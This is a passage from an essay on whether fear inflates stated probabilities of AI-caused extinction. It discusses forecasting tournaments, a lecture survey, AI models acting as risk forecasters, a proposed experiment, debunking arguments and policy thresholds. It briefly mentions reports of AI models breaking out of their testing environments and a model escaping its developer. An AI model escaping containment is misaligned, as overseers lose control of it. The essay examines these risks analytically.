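Sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe, like Drake Thomas's offer to burn his equity, are even weaker evidence of how likely the person thinks it is. In the models of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid even very small risks of extinction.

### Questions with answers

A researcher could use short-run questions, whose answers become known, to check whether a person habitually overestimates the chance of frightening events. Suppose Ruth forecasts 50 events over the next year, half of them frightening, such as a serious AI accident, and half dull, such as a change in the price of a computer chip. If worry inflates her figures, she should give too much probability to the frightening events and about the right amount to the dull ones. Because this compares each person's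 forecasts with their own, it doesn't matter whether worriers are better or worse forecasters in general.

The evidence so far is about general accuracy. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known answers, on topics including renewable energy, weapons and AI benchmarks. People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risks. Those who gave high figures for extinction were not noticeably worse forecasters, which is slight evidence against the idea that fear had clouded their judgment. But a question about the cost of hydrogen gave them little to fear, so accuracy on questions like that is a weak test of the idea.

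Even a perfect record on frightening short-run questions might not carry over to extinction estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that when it brought concerned and sceptical forecasters together in 2023, one of the most informative questions they could find that would be answered by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between them. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that extinction by AI is so unlike anything in the past that no record of events can support a number for it. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, is more hopeful that we might learn something about larger losses of life or money from smaller ones, which we can observe.

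### Predicting other people's predictions

The 2022 tournament rewarded people for predicting each other's answers, a method called *reciprocal scoring*. In its standard form, the organiser recruits people with good forecasting records, divides them into two teams that don't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. Whoever comes closest wins a prize. The organiser can score the predictions as soon as both teams have finished, even if the question is about 2100.

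Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can still lead them to research a question honestly rather than guess what is popular. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes three forecasters who win only if they all give the same answer. All three could say zero without doing any work. But if they know that one of them will research the question honestly, and they expect honest research to lead everyone to a similar answer, the other two do best by researching it too.

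Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people, who forecast things like COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather a few weeks ahead. The researchers promised one group prizes for being close to the truth, promised a second group prizes for being close to a panel of superforecasters, and told a third group that nobody would score them. The first two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of forecasts, the people predicting the panel did slightly worse than those predicting the truth.

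For extinction, reciprocal scoring would discourage forecasters from reporting worry that others don't share. If Ruth's worry turns 2% into 5.3% and she knows that the other team is calm, she will lose the prize by saying 5.3%. But if everyone else on both teams has the same worry, the best answer is 5.3% even for a calm forecaster who expects 2%. The method would likewise reward a shared reluctance to think about extinction.

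Karger and colleagues admit that people may misreport their beliefs when they expect others to be biased. Their remedy is to recruit only forecasters with strong records, but people earn those records by forecasting elections and economic data, which cause little dread. They also point out that a forecaster with private information has a reason to leave it out of the forecast. That could matter a good deal for AI, because most people who have seen the newest systems work for the companies that built them.

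### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a public lecture at Harvard to about 180 people. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, put questions and counterarguments to him for 35 minutes before the audience joined in. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at the start and end, and could match the answers of 89 people (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). The median probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

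The 20-point rise in the median makes the change in the audience's answers look larger than it was. Participants chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones, 40–60% and 60–80%. With 89 people, the median is the 45th answer, so one person changing their mind could raise it by 20 points if that increased the number of answers above 60% from 44 to 45. More than one person did change ranges, but 61% of the audience chose the same range before and after the talk, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

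| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. The arguments could explain this, since they were new to these people, but so could fear, since people who have lived with an idea for years have had time to get used to it. Any alarm Soares caused came at the same time as his arguments, and the survey didn't ask how worried anyone was.

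Participants also became more confident in their estimates, particularly the newcomers. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that the participants had updated their beliefs. That may be right, but a good speaker can also make people feel surer without giving them better reasons.

The study had no control group, so some of the change might have come from spending an hour on the subject, or from answering the same question twice in a room where everyone had just heard the case for a high number. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the social pressure and note that people who choose to attend such a lecture are unusual.

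A better version would have sent half of the people who signed up a plain written summary of the same arguments, then asked both groups about their worry as well as their estimates, both at the time and a month later. If fear had raised the estimates, they should fall as the fear wears off. A change based on the arguments should last longer, although people forget arguments too.

In a March 2024 experiment on 2,440 American adults, some participants read forecasts that human-level AI would arrive by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group read no forecast. Reading about rapid progress made people expect automation somewhat sooner but hardly changed their views on policy, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*. The 2060 forecast caused more worry about losing jobs within ten years than the 2026 forecast did, as ScienceBlog reports. The researchers suspect that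 people didn't believe the 2026 date. If so, worry depended on what people believed rather than on how alarming the text was, but to confirm this the experiment would have needed to ask participants whether they believed each date.

### Forecasters with nothing to lose

An AI model has no obvious reason to worry about extinction, so its estimates might seem to measure expectation alone. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, which publishes the median forecast of four leading models. Every week, each model searches the web, chooses what to read and submits its probabilities with a short explanation (*Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the first results for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity.

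| By | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The models gave higher figures than the experts, though they should have given lower ones if fear had inflated the experts' figures and the models were free of it. This is not good evidence against inflation, because the models did not reach their figures independently of people. They learned to write from human text, and they do their research on a web full of articles about Hubinger's 10%.

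*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) shows how strong this influence may be. Kauk asked 241 models the 2023 survey's question about AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, and 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas the middle 90% of AI researchers had ranged from 0% to 70%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are probably not independent judgments and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. More expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive, which might reflect better reasoning or better recall of published estimates.

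If worry raised the probabilities people wrote down, the models could have learned the raised numbers without anything like the worry. They seem to have learned subtler habits from text as well. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) attributes the structure of models' probability language to their training text. Taking the median of four models won't cancel a bias that all four learned from the same sources. Errors that forecasters share make a combined forecast worse, a problem that *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examines in AI forecasters.

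AIRO's figures still have some value. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, and Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says the remaining task is to learn how far this success extends to less ordinary ones. The four models' estimates for 2050 also ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so they were not all copying one number.

Models are also convenient subjects for the tests above, because a researcher can put the question to a fresh copy thousands of times, with and without a distressing story about a climbing accident first. Researchers have begun to study whether emotional prompts affect models' decisions, for example in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026). If the story raised a model's estimate of extinction, that would suggest the model had learned people's tendency to let emotion influence their estimates, as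 well as the estimates themselves. Kauk proposes a more demanding test, withholding published estimates from a model's training and checking whether its estimate is still 10%.

### A study that could tell the paths apart

No single test above separates all three paths, but a study of ordinary size could combine several of the tests. Two weeks before the experiment, researchers would ask 4,500 adults how worried they are about AI and how likely they think it is to cause human extinction by 2036. They would then randomly assign the participants to three groups of 1,500. One group would watch the film about the climbing accident. Another would read a summary of evidence that AI is more dangerous than most people think, written to be as unexciting as possible. The third would watch a film about gardening.

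Everyone would then answer the questions about worry and extinction again, half of them in percentages and half in odds. They would also give percentages for six AI events that could happen within six months, such as a government ordering a company to withdraw a model as unsafe.

The last part would measure expectation with money. For each of the six events, participants would choose between a ticket that pays £20 if the event happens and a ticket that pays £20 with a known chance, such as 5%. Someone who prefers the first ticket when the known chance is 5%, but the second when it is 10%, believes the event's probability is between 5% and 10%. One in ten participants would keep a ticket, so answering for effect could lower their chance of winning £20.

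| What the study would measure | If expectation causes worry | If worry changes expectation | If worry changes only the reported number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages after the climbing film | No change | Higher | Higher |
| Choice of tickets after the climbing film | No change | Event tickets worth more | No change |
| Worry about AI after the plain summary | Higher | No change | No change |

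A mixed result is quite likely because the paths can combine. If people cope with fear by minimizing the danger, the climbing film should lower their estimates instead of raising them. If it raises some people's estimates and lowers others', the average might not change, so the researchers should also check whether the answers became more spread out.

If stated log-odds have a standard deviation of 2, as in the two invented populations, groups of 1,500 would give the study a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift of

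2.8 × 2 × √(2 / 1,500) ≈ 0.20

which is the difference between 2% and about 2.4%. People who answer zero have no log-odds, so the study would have to record them as some very small number and check that the choice of number doesn't matter.

The tickets are the weakest part of the experiment. They can pay out only on events in the next six months, so the researchers would have to assume that fear affects beliefs about those events and about extinction in the same way. Money might also make people think harder, so a frightened person could sincerely state a high figure and then revise it when choosing tickets. Having half the participants choose tickets first would show whether this happens. Any summary of the dangers of AI will also stir some emotion, and if it frightened readers directly, their worry would rise whether or not their expectations did.

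AI researchers would be harder to recruit. With 300 in each group, the smallest shift the study could reliably detect would be from 2% to about 3.1%, so it would easily detect one as large as Ruth's, from 2% to 10%.

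## If a figure partly reflects worry, should it be discounted?

Nobody has run such a study on AI extinction, so a reader who hears Ruth's 10%, or Hubinger's, has to decide how to treat a figure that worry may have influenced. The reader may be tempted to lower it. Philosophers call the reasoning behind this a debunking argument. It criticises how a person came to hold a belief without offering evidence that the belief is false.

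### The debunking argument

Thurow (2018), in *Debunking and fully apt belief*, sets out a general form of the argument in order to apply it to religion. A version for Ruth looks like this:

1. Worry influenced Ruth's figure of 10%.
2. Her worry does not track the danger from AI.
3. A figure is weaker evidence about a danger if something that doesn't track the danger influenced it.
4. So Ruth's 10% is weaker evidence about the danger from AI.

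Someone who argues that a belief comes from fear can easily take for granted that the fear is unrelated to whether the belief is true. In Thurow's example, Joe tells Jane that she believes some police officers are innocent of murder only because she is afraid of black people. Jane's fear has nothing to do with what the officers did, so Joe has a good point. But if a hiker believes a bear is nearby because she is frightened, and she is frightened because she heard it growl, her fear is a fairly good guide.

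The second step therefore needs its own defence, and "tracking" is hard to define. One proposal is that a belief tracks the truth if the person would have given it up had it been false. But, as Thurow mentions, someone who drunkenly throws a dart backwards over their shoulder can reasonably believe that it will miss the bullseye, although they would have believed the same on the rare occasion when it was going to hit. Similarly, Ruth would probably put the chance of extinction at 10% whether the real danger was 5% or 15%, and Huang would probably put it at zero in either case. Nearly every forecaster would fail this test, so it can't distinguish the worried ones from the rest.

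Suppose a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and then learns that a researcher is alarmed, without learning why. How much the reader should change that estimate depends on how much likelier the alarm would be if AI were dangerous than if it were safe.

| Chance of alarm if AI is dangerous | Chance of alarm if AI is safe | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2% |
| 60% | 40% | 3% |
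| 90% | 10% | 16% |

The first row is the only one where the worry carries no information. It fits fear that comes from a film about a climbing accident, but it poorly fits fear that began when Ruth read about AI models breaking out of their testing environments. Even that fear, though, may depend more on how much coverage the story got than on how serious it was.

Thurow also argues that the debunking argument fails against people whose beliefs rest on arguments as well as on the suspect influence. If Ruth can reach 2% by multiplying the chances of three separate steps, her bad nights do not undermine that calculation, and they cast doubt only on the difference between 2% and 10%.

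### Discounting a figure is different from lowering it

Even if the debunking argument succeeds, it doesn't establish what number should replace Ruth's. If her figure is weaker evidence, readers should stay closer to what they would have believed without it, which may be higher than 10%.

Discounting Ruth's 10% for worry can lower one reader's estimate and raise another's. Suppose one reader starts at 1% and another at 30%, and each would normally move halfway towards her figure, measured in log-odds. They would end up at about 3% and 18%. If they decide that worry has made her figure less reliable and move only a quarter of the way, they end up at about 2% and 23%.

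A reader who knew the size and direction of the bias could correct for it. If worry always multiplied Ruth's odds by 2.7, the reader could divide by 2.7 to recover her expectation. But nobody has measured this bias in forecasts of AI extinction, and for some people the multiplier may be less than one, because they cope with fear by playing the danger down. Cutting every alarming figure to a fifth would therefore add a guess about the forecaster's bias to an estimate that is already a guess.

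### What a trained person's alarm may contain

An experienced nurse may feel uneasy about a patient before she can say why. A doctor would be wrong to dismiss this as only a feeling, since it may summarise small changes in colour, breathing and speech that she has learned to notice. An AI safety researcher's alarm could likewise summarise years of watching models behave in unexpected ways.

A little evidence suggests that knowledge and feeling can go together. Kahan's *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* describes an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials and devices. About 80% of participants had heard little or nothing about it, yet nearly 90% had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits. Feelings mattered more among the better informed, and still more among people to whom the researchers had just given information. If people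 used feelings mainly to make up for missing information, feelings should have mattered most among those who knew least.

This is evidence against treating emotion as a mere substitute for knowledge, but it doesn't show that the informed participants' feelings were accurate. People who know more about a technology may simply have more settled opinions, which shape both their feelings and their ratings. In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, the philosopher Sabine Roeser cites another survey in which scientists worried more than the public about nanotechnology. She infers that their worry came from understanding it, which is plausible, though the survey can't establish it.

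The nurse's unease is trustworthy because she has seen what happened to hundreds of earlier patients. Researchers get similar feedback on some questions about AI, such as whether a new training method makes a model more deceptive, but they get none on extinction. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly distinguishes "proximate" estimates, such as how often current safety techniques fail, from the "ultimate" estimate of extinction, which no tested model connects to them. A researcher's alarm therefore deserves more weight as a warning about the next system than as support for the specific figure of 10%.

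### Emotions as a guide to what matters

Roeser defends emotions on different grounds, arguing that they help people notice moral features of a risk that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such as whether the people exposed agreed to it and whether those who benefit are the ones in danger. She reports that Slovic and his colleagues also hold that emotions show us what we value, although Slovic thinks analysis should correct emotions.

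This fits AI well. A few companies are creating a risk for eight billion people, most of whom have had no say, and someone could reasonably be angry about that whether the risk is 10%, 2% or 0.1%. But the defence doesn't support the number as an estimate of likelihood. In *Ethical intuitions about risks*, Roeser accepts that intuitions are a bad guide to how large a risk is and defends them only as a guide to whether it is morally acceptable. She also treats fear as more ambiguous than sympathy or indignation, because it can rest on false information, which facts should correct. If Ruth expects 2% and is appalled that anyone would take that chance, she should say so, because saying 10% hides a moral judgment inside a factual one.

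Sunstein is much more suspicious of public fear. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argued that psychological and social pressures inflate people's estimates of many risks, and that governments should leave regulation to experts who are insulated from politics and weigh costs against benefits. He suggested that the best way to calm people about an improbable danger may be to change the subject, since reassuring them keeps the danger in their minds.

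*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) replied that the fears Sunstein calls irrational often express people's values. People with egalitarian values tend to worry about industrial pollution, while individualists tend to worry that gun control will leave them defenceless. If so, experts who disregard these fears also disregard citizens' views about what kind of society they want. *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* (Kahan and Slovic, 2006), a rejoinder to Sunstein, added that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing such perceptions as failures of reasoning.

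Their reply is a good reason to let the public help decide which risks are acceptable, but it weakens the case for trusting anyone's stated probability. If people judge a hazard more dangerous because it offends their values, their estimates track those values, which supports the second step of the debunking argument. Kahan also thinks emotions are open to criticism, since they can be right or wrong depending on the values they express.

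Sunstein's remedy of having experts calculate costs and benefits is hard to apply to extinction from AI, because the experts would need a probability and would have to take it from the same disputed forecasts.

### Should governments use the figures at all?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI should not inform policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they call these estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers" and say they mainly reflect how much different groups "fret about AI".

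In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic from past cases, a reliable theory, or a good track record. The first two can work even for extinction, as they do for asteroids. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. For AI, forecasters have no comparable set of past cases or theory.

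A good forecasting record is limited evidence that someone estimates tiny risks accurately, because ordinary scoring barely penalises overstating them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event and report it, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another.

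That result depends on averaging over all the forecasts, most of which are the same for both people. An evaluator who looked only at the rare events could learn much more. If someone gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated events and none of them happens, they have very probably been overestimating, because a well-calibrated forecaster would see that outcome less than 1% of the time. It is harder to tell whether skill at forecasting these events carries over to forecasting extinction.

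Narayanan and Kapoor consider why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as belonging to a community that takes it for granted. In a footnote, they decline to examine underestimation in the same way, because people use high figures to argue for laws that restrict freedom and so bear the burden of proof. That principle concerns who must justify a law, and it gives no reason to think that high figures are less accurate than low ones. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the danger. A commenter on the essay asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the danger reliably.

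After Hubinger's post, Shendruk (2026) made the same objection as Gold in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, arguing that P(doom) has no data behind it and calling the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". She also thinks it distracts from present harms, of which one database has recorded more than 1,600 incidents. But Hoes and Gilardi found no such distraction in their experiments.

Harford asks what the figures are for. People sometimes make forecasts to start a conversation, attract attention or build a reputation, and an accurate forecast may still be useless. He describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully predicted the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether that power would come from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a government that knew the chance of extinction was exactly 10% would not know whether to guard against a terrorist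 using a chatbot or a model that escapes from its developer.

None of these objections shows that the danger is small. Marcus writes in *p(doom)*, "Just because we can’t estimate something well doesn’t mean it can’t kill us." When he wrote this in 2023, he was not very worried about extinction, though he thought a catastrophe that killed at least 1% of humanity was much more likely. His argument is sound, but it applies to every danger that people estimate badly, including some that deserve no money. To choose between them, a government still needs some idea of which are more likely.

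As an alternative, Cosmos Institute proposes doing without the headline number. Governments already prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the chance of the next one, by funding several approaches, setting thresholds for observable harm and starting with cheap measures they can reverse. This works well for harms that build up gradually, but less well if the first clear sign of trouble comes too late to reverse anything, which is what many worried researchers expect.

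### Checking the reasons

In October 2026, Gowers tried to work out how worried he should be. He had recently joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians working on AI safety, because he didn't know the answer and thought the stakes justified finding out. He describes the debate in layers, starting with the arguments that first occur to people, followed by the standard replies and then the replies to those. He says his doubts came from the first layer until recently. In a conversation in January 2025, for example, he argued that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill anyone.

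A debunker could discount Gowers's lack of concern because of his earlier reluctance to think about the subject, just as they could discount Ruth's 10% because of her bad nights. Gowers responded by reading the replies to his arguments, which is a better remedy than adding a few percentage points to an estimate to make up for avoiding the subject.

Readers can do something similar with other people's figures by asking for the reasons, the period and the definition. The period can change when someone repeats a figure. Hubinger said "within the next decade", but Shendruk's article restates his claim as a chance of destruction by 2030. It also helps to ask what the speaker assumes people will do about the danger. According to Marcus, Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, once put the overall probability at 19%, said she might change it the next day, and added that people could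 alter the risk by acting differently.

The same questions apply to low figures. Someone who looks for fear behind Hubinger's 10% should also look for enthusiasm or self-interest behind Huang's zero. Roeser points out that excitement about their own technology, or the need for funding and prestige, can bias experts. Neither Huang's stake in selling chips nor Hubinger's worry makes his figure wrong, but both should be able to say what evidence would change their minds.

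The worry is still worth hearing about. If Ruth says that she lies awake over AI and never thinks about asteroids, an official learns something about her priorities and can act on it without treating it as a measurement of the danger.

### When 10% and 2% lead to the same decision

Marcus quotes Aryeh Englander, a graduate student working on these estimates, who says people care about P(doom) only insofar as it affects particular decisions. Englander suggests first finding the probability at which the decision would change. If every plausible estimate falls on the same side of that threshold, nobody needs a more exact figure.

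Suppose a group of governments is considering two policies, each of which would remove one-hundredth of the risk of extinction from AI. A programme of safety inspections would cost £100 billion, and a long delay to the most advanced systems would cost £8 trillion, including lost benefits. The governments are willing to spend £2 million to save a life and count only the eight billion people now alive.

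| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Most the governments should pay | Inspections (£100 billion) | Delay (£8 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 million | £16 trillion | Worth it | Worth it |
| 2% | 1.6 million | £3.2 trillion | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 0.38% | 304,000 | £608 billion | Worth it | Not worth it |
| 1 in 30 million | About 3 | About £5 million | Not worth it | Not worth it |

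The inspections are worth their cost at any probability above about 0.06%. An official who suspects that worry has raised an estimate from 2% to 10% can approve them without resolving that suspicion, and even the superforecasters' 0.38% would be high enough. The threshold for the delay is 5%, so that decision depends on whether the official uses 2% or 10%.

The estimate that each policy would remove one-hundredth of the risk is at least as uncertain as the risk itself. If the inspections removed only one ten-thousandth, their threshold would rise to about 6%, and the choice between 2% and 10% would matter for them too. Gowers's calculation depends entirely on a reduction of this kind. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, whether the risk fell from 10% to 9.9% or from 2% to 1.9%.
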